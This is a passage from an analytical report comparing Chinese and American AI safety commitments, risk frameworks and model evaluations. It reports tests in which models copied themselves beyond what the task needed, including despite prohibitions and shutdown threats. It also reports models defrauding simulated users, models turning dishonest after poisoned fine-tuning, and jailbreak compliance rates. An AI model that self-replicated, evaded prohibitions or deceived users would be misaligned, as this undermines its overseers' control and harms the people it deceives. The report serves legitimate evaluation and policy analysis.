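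Chinese state media responded in commercial terms. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) mentions the removal order alongside news that Microsoft and Amazon offer Chinese models to their customers. It cites Stanford University's AI Index for the gap between the two countries, which gave the leading American model a 2.7% advantage in the Arena ratings in March 2026. Those ratings come from people's votes between pairs of answers and have an arbitrary zero point, so a percentage gap between two of them has no clear meaning. CAISI's eight-month figure measures something else, and each side can keep quoting an American figure that suits it.

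## China's industry safety commitments and national risk frameworks

CAISI's reports show how Chinese models behave after release. To learn what developers do before release, an American official has to rely on Chinese documents. Companies have signed voluntary safety commitments, a national standards committee publishes a framework of AI risks, and a state-backed laboratory has helped draw up thresholds for the most serious risks. None of these measures binds developers. China does require developers to test and register a generative AI service before offering it to the public, but those tests mostly concern the content of the answers.

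### What the companies promised

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafted the commitments. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which signed under its Chinese name, Zhipu. Moonshot AI was not on the first list of signatories.

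The companies promised to have red-teaming specialists test each model before releasing or updating it. For large models, they promised to prioritize testing understanding, reasoning and decision-making, as well as performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The testing commitment does not mention cyberattacks or weapons. A company could reasonably claim to have met it by testing a model on medical and legal questions, without ever trying to make the model produce attack code.

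The companies promised to explain their safety measures and to tell the public about each model's capabilities, limitations and risks. They did not promise to publish test scores. They also agreed to name a person responsible for safety, protect training data and infrastructure, and share the findings of safety research.

No one has the job of inspecting the companies. They accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", and CAICT hosts a website where they describe what they have done. CAICT (2026), in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, counts 22 signatories and reports that 18 companies disclosed 43 practices in July 2025, including team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. One practice from each of the 18 companies for each of the six commitments would have made 108, though CAICT calls the 43 "typical" practices, so the companies may have submitted more. A foreign reader can learn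 from such a list that a company has a red team, but not how often the team got past the safeguards.

CAICT also writes that testing could in future verify what companies disclose, which implies that nobody was routinely doing this in January 2026. The admission goes against CAICT's interest, so an American reader can give it more weight than the list of practices.

CAICT tests models that companies choose to register, so a company that expects to do badly can stay out. It invited companies to register models for assessment in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. CAICT's own safety benchmark has also narrowed. It began in April 2024 with topics such as a model's tendency to seek power, but an update in May 2025 covered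 only hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

In July 2025, CnAISDA issued an expanded version, which CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) prints in Chinese and English. It adds commitments to cooperate internationally and to guard against misuse "in high-risk scenarios", but omits the earlier promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls DeepSeek's absence from this second round notable. The absence may mean little, because representatives of research institutes, not companies, launched the new version.

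### Compared with the Seoul commitments

Seven months before the Chinese commitments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but only one Chinese developer, Z.ai. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. All three Chinese companies also signed the Chinese commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some identical wording in the two texts and concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese ones.

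| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Reaching a limit | Do not develop or deploy the model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | No equivalent |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external testers look for severe and novel threats | Specialists test each model before release or update |
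| Outside assessment | Explain what part governments and other outsiders play, if any | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" |
| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework and report on progress | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks |
| Data | No equivalent | Detect poisoned training data and encrypt operational data |
| Infrastructure | Protect unreleased model weights | Run penetration tests and prepare for incidents |
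| Open models | No specific promise | Take "appropriate safety measures" |
| Research | Study the risks that AI poses to society | Study bias, discrimination and uncontrollable behaviour in agents and robots |

The Chinese text is more specific about data and open models, which matter a great deal to companies like DeepSeek. It also includes a new red-team test with every update. The Seoul text is stronger on what a company will do if a test goes badly, which is what concerns a rival most. A company that publishes a threshold and knowingly releases a model that exceeds it has visibly broken its promise, while a company that promised only to test could release the same model and still keep its promise.

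Singer suggests that Chinese officials may have seen red lines as too restrictive at a time when they wanted to show support for the AI industry. The difference may be smaller than it appears, since the Seoul signatories choose their own thresholds and could set them very high.

### The national framework

China's most official statement of what counts as an AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published on 15 September 2025, a year after the first version. TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law, and version 2.0 has the same standing.

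Framework 2.0 introduced five risk grades, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on where people use the system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. A chatbot that helps a few hundred pupils with homework would get a low grade, and the same model would get a much higher one if it controlled a regional power grid. The grades indicate how much care a company should take. Because TC260 did not tie any grade to a score, a foreign reader cannot use them to interpret a test result, and two honest assessors could put the same model in different grades.

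TC260 also gave more attention to catastrophic risks in version 2.0 of its framework. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the concerns that grew, although the Communist Party's focus on "information content risks" remained. The worry is that a model could give extremists weapons knowledge that only specialists have had until now. TC260 also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's general principles, in a clause about trustworthy use. It uses "loss of control" to mean an AI system escaping human direction, for instance by copying itself or acquiring resources nobody meant it to have.

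Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. The preface to the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026) says that models already show signs of improving themselves at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement will exceed what humans can foresee and control. It also warns that AI has made cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. The committee kept the appendix on grading, which is three pages long in the Chinese text, and added nine pages on managing the risks of AI agents.

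Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a CAC technical centre, told state media that routine professional testing was urgently needed to check for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to assess the strength of safeguards. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes him and Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, who described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The framework is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they deal with a company, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

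### Red lines from Shanghai

The Chinese document closest to the Seoul model is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published in July 2025. For each serious risk, it sets a red line for an intolerable outcome and a yellow line for early signs that an AI model is gaining abilities that could lead to that outcome. Assessors judge where a model falls relative to these lines by considering where it will be deployed, who or what might cause the harm, and what the model can do.

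The developer of a model below the yellow line, in the green zone, can release it normally and keep monitoring it. If the model is above the yellow line, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards and restrict who can use it. If it is above the red line, the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both. American and Chinese testers who agreed on where the lines were could therefore agree on what a developer should do about a result, which the TC260 grades do not make possible.

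AI Frontiers reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI also published an analysis of Chinese and foreign models based on the framework, and that the laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software built by UK AISI. Using Inspect makes the measurements easier for a foreign government to repeat, but it does not make the framework's risk thresholds binding. Neither Shanghai AI Laboratory nor Concordia decides when DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai releases a model. The archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* shows that Concordia reported in August 2026 that several models had crossed a key threshold on its monitoring platform, but no developer was required to withdraw a model as a result.

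### The tests that companies have to pass

China's compulsory regime requires a company to complete a safety assessment and file it with the CAC before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. TC260's 2024 technical rules for this assessment list 31 kinds of unacceptable content or service. The largest groups cover political and otherwise illegal content, discrimination, and violations of other people's rights.

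The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit keeps a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything.

These are actual pass marks, which the voluntary documents lack, but they measure a different danger. An early draft of the rules mentioned AI deception and biological weapons as long-term risks, but the first draft of the national standard meant to replace those rules did not mention long-term risks. The standard's drafters included the companies MiniMax and 01.AI and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

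The regime also covers services offered to the public in China, but not the release of open-weight models. A test of how a chatbot in China answers political questions does little to protect an American hospital that runs a downloaded Chinese model.

Chinese authorities do enforce content rules. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊*, a digest by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree (2026). Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that in April 2026 ten government bodies also told universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review their own AI projects.

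### Reasons for Washington to dismiss the documents

An American sceptic can question CAICT's independence, because it drafted the commitments, hosts the companies' disclosures, runs the tests and answers to a ministry that wants the industry to succeed. The companies have published descriptions of their procedures but few results, and a Chinese official says that important tests are missing.

The word "safety" is also a problem because its Chinese equivalent, *anquan*, covers both safety and security, and in official use extends to the security of the political system. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research finding that political requirements increasingly appear in China's technical standards for generative AI. A developer could truthfully report that its model passed 95% of a safety test when most of the questions were about politics. An American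 who took that figure as evidence about weapons or hacking would be misled.

The state can also overrule its companies. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's aims for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists. Fearon's commitment problem applies here too, because a developer that sincerely intended to stop at a red line might not be able to if the government wanted the model for its armed forces.

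A sceptic can also doubt that catastrophic risks matter much to Chinese officials. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) concluded that Chinese regulators still focus mainly on content rather than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. The think tank may be right about the likelihood, but its ranking makes the general principle in Framework 2.0 look less urgent than its wording suggests.

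### Reasons to take them seriously

Governments have less reason to posture when they address their own companies than when they address other countries. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) left out international declarations for this reason. It compared 44 American and Chinese policy and corporate documents, collected in April 2024, and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk category it tracked except privacy. Chinese officials who warn Chinese engineers about unreliable systems probably believe the systems are unreliable.

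This argument applies better to internal rules than to the commitments and the TC260 framework. The Chinese text of the July 2025 commitments calls self-discipline a key to winning the trust of "society" (社会), while the official English text has "the international community". TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework in Chinese and English in a single document. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents the series as carrying out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme. Beijing clearly wanted foreigners to read these documents. The registration rules are a better example of a text meant for domestic use, and they are mostly about content.

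A promise to a ministry may also carry more weight in China than a promise to the public in America. Singer notes that in 2019 and 2020 the same industry alliance issued recommendations and a pledge that later formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in December 2024 could therefore expect some of its promises to become law.

Defenders of the Chinese companies can point out that the American commitments are also voluntary, though this argument is weaker now than it was in 2024. California passed a transparency law for advanced AI in 2025, New York followed that December, and Illinois adopted an AI safety law in July 2026. But no one enforces the Seoul commitments, and an American company that breaks them mainly risks harm to its reputation.

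### What the signatories did

DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments in December 2024. Five months later it released R1-0528, which CAISI found easy to jailbreak. DeepSeek may still have kept its promise, which required testing but no particular result. It may have red-teamed the model, seen results like CAISI's and released it anyway. An American reader would therefore have learned very little about R1-0528 from DeepSeek's signature.

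Z.ai had signed both sets of commitments. The commitments, a year of technical progress, or both may have helped GLM-5.2 resist hijacking better than DeepSeek's earlier models. But GLM-5.2 still helped CAISI's testers build exploits, although Z.ai had agreed in Seoul to look for severe threats.

Neither Chinese nor American companies have a clean record on the Seoul commitments. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that compliance was patchy around the world and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. The American companies had at least published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented theirs, based on the companies' own survey answers. The institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs.

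Eight months later, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. xAI and Mistral had signed commitments in Seoul, as had Anthropic, which ranked first. DeepSeek had signed in China. The institute is an American advocacy group that has long warned about AI, so a Chinese reader may discount its grades, although it also failed American and French companies. The results support both the Chinese complaint that weak safety is not unique to China and the American complaint that DeepSeek's signature was a poor guide to its conduct.

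Some developers have since taken steps that cost more than signing the commitments did. Headlines in Concordia AI's archive for September and October 2026 report a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi, and a new safety department at ByteDance, whose cloud business was an early signatory. A staged release delays revenue, and curbs on a model may drive some customers away. Moonshot was not an early signatory, so the curbs on Kimi are hard to attribute to the commitments.

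On this record, the sceptics are right that nobody outside the Chinese system verifies the promises and that the signatories publish too little. The case for treating this as proof of bad faith is weaker, since Western signatories with free courts and a free press have also fallen short. China's compulsory tests show that it does regulate its AI companies, but they provide little evidence about biological weapons risk.

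### How much a promise is worth without a result

A signature is weak evidence of safety because careful and careless companies have much the same reasons to sign. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, that 90% of careful ones would sign and that 80% of careless ones would. The likelihood ratio for a signature is then 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, and learning that a company signed raises the chance that it is careful only from 50% to 53%. A refusal would be more informative. Only 10% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones would refuse, so the chance that a company which refused is careful falls to 33%. (Absence from a list is not the same as refusal, because nobody may have asked the company to sign.)

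The documents are more useful for showing which dangers both countries recognise. In its framework, TC260, a Chinese state body, officially recognises AI-assisted weapons and loss of control as dangers. If CAISI reported that a Chinese model could give real help with a pathogen, Beijing would find it awkward to dismiss the danger as an American preoccupation, though it could still dispute the measurement or distrust the proposed remedy.

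A precise promise also gives outsiders something to test against. If a developer adopted the Shanghai thresholds and named the tests it would use, anyone who downloaded its model could run those tests and expose a broken promise. That risk would discourage developers from making promises they did not expect to keep, so the promise would be stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio well above 1.13. The December 2024 commitments do not create such a risk, because a company can satisfy the testing clause whatever its tests find.

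Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new standards working group on AI safety. At its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for countries to explore mutual recognition of evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. To recognise a result, a foreign government would need to know at least the model tested, the test used and the score. China's industry safety commitments do not require signatories to publish those three facts.

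## Chinese tests of Chinese and American models

Several Chinese institutions publish test scores even though the commitments do not require them to. Some test American models alongside Chinese ones and often report faults in the Chinese models.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's 18 models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) contains the largest set of results. The laboratory tested nine American models, eight Chinese and one French, all available by 10 July 2025. The American models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Chinese models were DeepSeek's V3 and R1-0528 and six from Alibaba's Qwen family. Concordia AI ran the biology and chemistry tests.

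The laboratory sorted the results into the green, yellow and red zones of its risk framework, and no model reached red. Every model was green for cyberattacks and for "uncontrolled AI R&D", which means secretly pursuing other aims during AI development. For deception and self-replication, most were green, but several reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most were yellow. It did not assign a zone for collusion between AI agents, because that risk depends on society as well as the model.

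The zones do not separate Chinese models from American ones, but the scores behind them show some differences:

| Test | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Qwen-2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved (CyBench) | 25% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| Score for realistic attacks (PACEbench) | 13% | 0% | 32% | 38% | 17% |
| Errors found in biology protocols (experts: 38%) | 21% | 18% | 45% | 45% | 15% |
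| Hazardous biology requests refused | 50% | 33% | 88% | 75% | 56% |
| Conversations that moved a person's opinion | 57% | 41% | 63% | 54% | 44% |
| Trials in which the model made too many copies of itself | 10% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 10% |
| Simulated users defrauded | 41% | 2% | 11% | 6% | 4% |

American models were generally more capable of causing harm. On PACEbench, the laboratory's own test of more realistic attacks, the closed models were all American, and each scored higher than every open-weight model. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini beat human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In the persuasion test, 8,913 people rated their agreement with a statement before and after talking to a model, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed the most people's minds.

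Chinese models had weak safeguards more often than American models. DeepSeek's V3 refused 13% of the hazardous biology requests, and most of the Qwen models refused about a third or fewer. But in chemistry, both countries' models had poor safeguards. On one set of dangerous questions, V3 refused 3% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 4%.

In the fraud test, ten AI agents tried to swindle 100 simulated users of a social network. R1-0528's agents defrauded the most users, 41, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's with 17. When the laboratory stopped R1-0528's agents from cooperating, they defrauded only 17. The simulated users were also AI agents, which may be more gullible than people. In the persuasion tests, Claude Sonnet 4 shifted the opinions of simulated people in 94% of conversations and those of real people in 63%.

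The laboratory called DeepSeek's R1 the most dangerous model in the fraud test. An American who suspects a state-backed laboratory of protecting Chinese companies would not have expected that finding, although it hurt DeepSeek more than the laboratory and so was not strictly against the laboratory's own interest.

### How reliable the zones are

Shanghai AI Laboratory set the yellow line for hacking at 40% of the CyBench challenges, well above R1's top score of 25%. It proposed that line after seeing the results, so it may have chosen one that every model would pass. But the choice did not favour China. On PACEbench, an American model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came closest to the 50% line, with 42%.

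If the two set-ups were comparable, CAISI's scores on the same benchmark two months later would put GPT-5 (73.5%) in the yellow zone and DeepSeek V3.1 (40%) exactly on the line. Both models were newer than the ones tested in Shanghai, which probably explains much of the difference. Elicitation may also explain some of it, because the laboratory gave each model only one attempt per challenge, with a limit of 30 messages.

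The laboratory also tested the closed American models through the companies' public interfaces, with the usual safeguards in place, whereas American government testers often get versions without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, sometimes refused to take part in the fraud test, so its low score there partly reflects those refusals and may understate what the model could do for someone who got around them.

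The laboratory is open about many of these limits. It describes its biology tests as "low-elicitation" and notes that it had no access to some of the more hazardous private tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. It also did not study how much the models help people with dangerous tasks. It rated every model green on hacking, but added that it could not rule out that frontier models had crossed the yellow lines.

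The report's hacking scores are also inconsistent. The table lists V3 at 10% and R1 at 25%, but the conclusions list V3 at 25% and R1 at 7.5%. The discrepancy does not change any zone, but it gives a distrustful reader an easy reason to dismiss the report.

For version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, eight of them Chinese and five American. These included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7, but nothing from DeepSeek. They updated five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and the biology and chemistry tests, where the first edition's results had been least reassuring.

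The models tested in the new edition still failed hacking challenges that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. Reasoning models had become much more persuasive. When 1–5% of the data used for further training was bad, models became dishonest in unrelated areas. Written safety reminders only superficially protected agents from picking up bad habits. The overview table no longer has the first edition's column of zones, so it is harder for an official in Washington or Beijing to tell which results should change a decision.

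### Models that copy themselves

In the self-replication test, Shanghai AI Laboratory asked each model to keep an overloaded computer service running. A model could sensibly do this by starting more copies of itself, and most did. Making more than three copies was a worse sign, because the job did not need that many. Qwen-2.5-72B made more than three in all ten trials, for a total of 66. The Claude models made 20 copies each and never made more than three in a trial.

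The laboratory repeated the test with four of the models and forbade them to use the system's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini's copying rate fell from 90% to 20%. When the laboratory also warned o4-mini that it would be shut down and replaced if it failed, the rate rose to 30%. The laboratory interpreted this as a response to "survival pressure", but the model copied itself in only one more trial out of ten.

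Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in every trial, even after it was told not to use the resources. The laboratory still described the risk as minimal because the model never made more copies than the task needed. A stricter tester would have counted the copying as disobedience, so the laboratory was lenient toward an American company on this point.

Researchers at Fudan University had made a stronger claim in December 2024, that AI had crossed a red line. They reported that agents built on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. Shanghai AI Laboratory's rates for the same two models were 70% and 100%, but the tasks differed, and with so few trials, gaps of 10 or 20 points could easily be due to chance. In a second paper in 2025, the Fudan researchers reported that 11 of 32 systems had copied themselves, including some small enough to run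 on a personal computer.

The Fudan team presented its first result as a challenge to OpenAI and Google, which had reported that their leading models posed a very low risk of self-replication. The team had not tested those models, so its result does not contradict the companies' findings.

The Fudan success rates are easier to accept than the conclusion about a red line. The researchers gave the models access to their own files and the tools to run them. A model escaping from a company's data centre would also have to get past security, pay for computing power and avoid being noticed. RepliBench, a test UK AISI published in April 2025, covers several of these obstacles. UK AISI concluded that the models it tested could do many of the component tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The British and Chinese results are compatible because the Fudan team tested only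 part of what an escape would require.

### DeepSeek's safety tests in Nature

DeepSeek released R1 and a first version of its paper on the model in January 2025. The journal Nature published the paper in September, after eight outside experts had reviewed it. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added detail about R1's training data and safety.

DeepSeek concluded that R1 on its own was moderately safe, comparable with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and that its safety was superior with the company's risk control system, which screens requests and answers. It also acknowledged that people could use jailbreaks to get dangerous content from the model. The moderate rating is more credible than the praise for the risk control system, because a company has little to gain from calling its own product only moderately safe.

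The Shanghai results allow a rough check of the comparison with GPT-4o, though they cover later versions of both models. On Shanghai AI Laboratory's four sets of dangerous biology and chemistry questions, R1 refused somewhat less often than GPT-4o on three and more often on the fourth, so DeepSeek's description was about right. But GPT-4o was an old model to compare against by September 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini refused more often than R1 on all four sets.

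In the same month, CAISI reported that R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak. Both this finding and the milder description, "moderate", can be accurate. DeepSeek's filter protects people who use its own service, but someone who downloads R1 can run it without the filter. CAISI also compared R1 with newer American models.

Peer review made DeepSeek disclose more, which helps foreign readers, and it let reviewers object to unsupported claims. But reviewers mostly judge what a company has written and do not normally repeat its experiments. An American official who doubted DeepSeek's scores would have learned more if CAISI had run the same tests on the same version of R1.

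### Grades without names

In July 2025, CAICT, the ministry think tank that drafted the industry's safety commitments, tested the safety of 15 Chinese models that write code: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. According to the newsletter ChinAI, CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. After finding these results, Jeffrey Ding withdrew the newsletter's earlier conclusion that CAICT's safety benchmark had narrowed.

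CAICT rated 11 of the 15 models as medium or high risk, a severe verdict from a body whose ministry wants the industry to succeed. But CAICT left most of the models anonymous, so a bad grade did their developers little harm. A hospital could not use the grades to choose between Qwen and GLM, and CAISI could not test the two high-risk models to see whether it agreed.

A joint test of R1 by CAICT and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of the model's reasoning. "Sensitive" could include politics, so the figure is weak evidence about weapons or hacking risks. CAICT also reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it, but it gave neither the model's name nor the starting rate. A foreign reader therefore cannot tell whether the rate rose from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%.

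CAICT's plans for 2026 included tests of programming models, AI smartphones and the platforms companies use to develop models. Results that name the products tested would be much more useful abroad than another set of anonymous grades.

### The warning about Claude Code

In July 2026, China's National Vulnerability Database, which the country's industry ministry runs, issued a warning about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The warning resembles American warnings about DeepSeek. Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*, reports that the database called the tool "a serious threat" to Chinese users. The warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, which date from April to late June.

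*China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports the database's allegation that these versions could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without their consent. Specialist technology media had published similar allegations the week before, and Alibaba had told its employees it would ban the tool. Alibaba's engineers had examined the code and found that it checked for Chinese time zones and certain network characteristics, according to *China Warns Users of 'Security Backdoor Vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026).

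Chow reports that a week before the official warning, Anthropic acknowledged hiding code in Claude Code to track users' locations. The company said it was trying to stop illicit distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Pakistan Today's *China warns of backdoor in Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) reports that an engineer on the tool called the feature an anti-abuse experiment and said Anthropic would roll it back. Anthropic denied that the code was malicious spyware. After the database's warning, it added that it had never authorised people in China to use Claude Code.

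Anthropic accepted that the hidden code existed but disputed that it was dangerous. In its point about authorisation, Anthropic addressed who was entitled to use the tool but did not answer the complaint about consent. But the Chinese side's term "backdoor" was strong, because it usually means a hidden way into a system, and the published allegations were about information going out.

The Chinese remedy was milder than the American one for DeepSeek. The database's advice was to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code, so users could keep using Claude Code. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products altogether. The database also listed version numbers, which made its claim easier for outsiders to check. Its advice could not have been a public reply to the American order, which did not become public until October.

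Both governments were worried about a foreign company collecting their own users' data and acted to protect those users. Neither was evaluating what a model could do. No US agency appears to have taken up the Chinese warning. If the code checked only for signs of use in China, US agencies may have seen little danger to Americans, although customers anywhere might object to hidden tracking in a tool that reads their code.

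### Foreign tests of Kimi

Foreign tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 offer a partial check on the Chinese results. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Four closed models had completed the same attack in earlier tests, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

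Shanghai AI Laboratory found in 2025 that no model could finish the lab's own multi-stage attack, and in February 2026 Liu and colleagues still reported failures in long tasks. The foreign result is for K3, which came out five months later, so it suggests that the earlier Chinese results are out of date but does not contradict them. The two sides agree that the best closed American models are stronger attackers than Chinese open-weight ones, and that the Chinese models' safeguards are often weak. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and those of V3 and Qwen had rarely stopped them from answering dangerous questions.

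In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026), an independent researcher, also tested K3's safety, honesty and knowledge of dangerous subjects, using two configurations. In one, Moonshot hosted the model with reasoning on and the company's filter active. In the other, a third party hosted the published weights with reasoning off and no filter. Testing both comes closer to how people use an open-weight model than testing one version does. But because the filter and the reasoning changed together, a difference in results could not be attributed to either one alone.

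### Which findings foreign readers believe

Chinese researchers treat some American results as evidence of risk. Liu and colleagues justify their new edition partly by citing METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Shanghai AI Laboratory says the danger was growing quickly, citing OpenAI's decision to rate ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and Anthropic's decision to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Both companies accepted extra restrictions on their own products, which makes their warnings more credible. The laboratory also draws on the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. These researchers' judgements do not show what the Chinese government believes.

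Western institutions show less sign of relying on Chinese results. AI Frontiers and ChinAI have described them for English-speaking readers, but no Western institute appears to have rerun the Shanghai tests. Much of the work would be easy to repeat because the laboratory used many public benchmarks. Rerunning its biology refusal tests on R1 and GPT-4o would require only the published questions and access to the two models.

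Western readers sometimes emphasize the less alarming finding. In covering the same assessment of Kimi K3, TechInformed used a headline about the completed attack, while The Decoder used one about K3's weakness, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. With so few examples, it is hard to say whether Western readers in general give more weight to Chinese reports of danger than to Chinese reports of safety.

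American readers who expect a Chinese laboratory to favor Chinese models would have good reason to give more weight to results that go against that bias. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader gives a Chinese model a 50% chance of having a serious fault. She expects the laboratory to report half of the real faults in Chinese models and to raise a false alarm about only 5% of the sound ones. A reported fault then raises her estimate to 91%, but an all-clear lowers it only to 34%. For American models, she expects the laboratory to report 95% of real faults but also to raise a false alarm about half of the sound models. If she again starts at 50%, a reported fault raises her estimate to only 66%, while an all-clear lowers it to 9%.

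By this reasoning, American officials should give the most weight to the Shanghai findings on R1's success at fraud, Qwen's excessive copying and Claude's restraint in the copying test. But the reasoning is weaker where the laboratory tested Chinese and American models in the same experiment. In the persuasion test, which used the same topics and scale for both models, Claude Sonnet 4 had a success rate of 63% and R1 had a rate of 57%. An American who cites R1's figure as a warning would need a specific reason to reject Claude's.

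## How China received the claims about Claude Mythos

Chinese laboratories can test most American models through the developers' public services, but nobody in China could officially use Claude Mythos when Anthropic issued a warning about it in April 2026. Chinese readers had to judge the warning without testing the model themselves, and Anthropic stood to gain if they believed it.

### The announcement and the request for access

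On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, which describes its tests and risks, that it had decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities.

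The company instead gave the model to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Eleven outside partners joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 others. None of the eleven was Chinese. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

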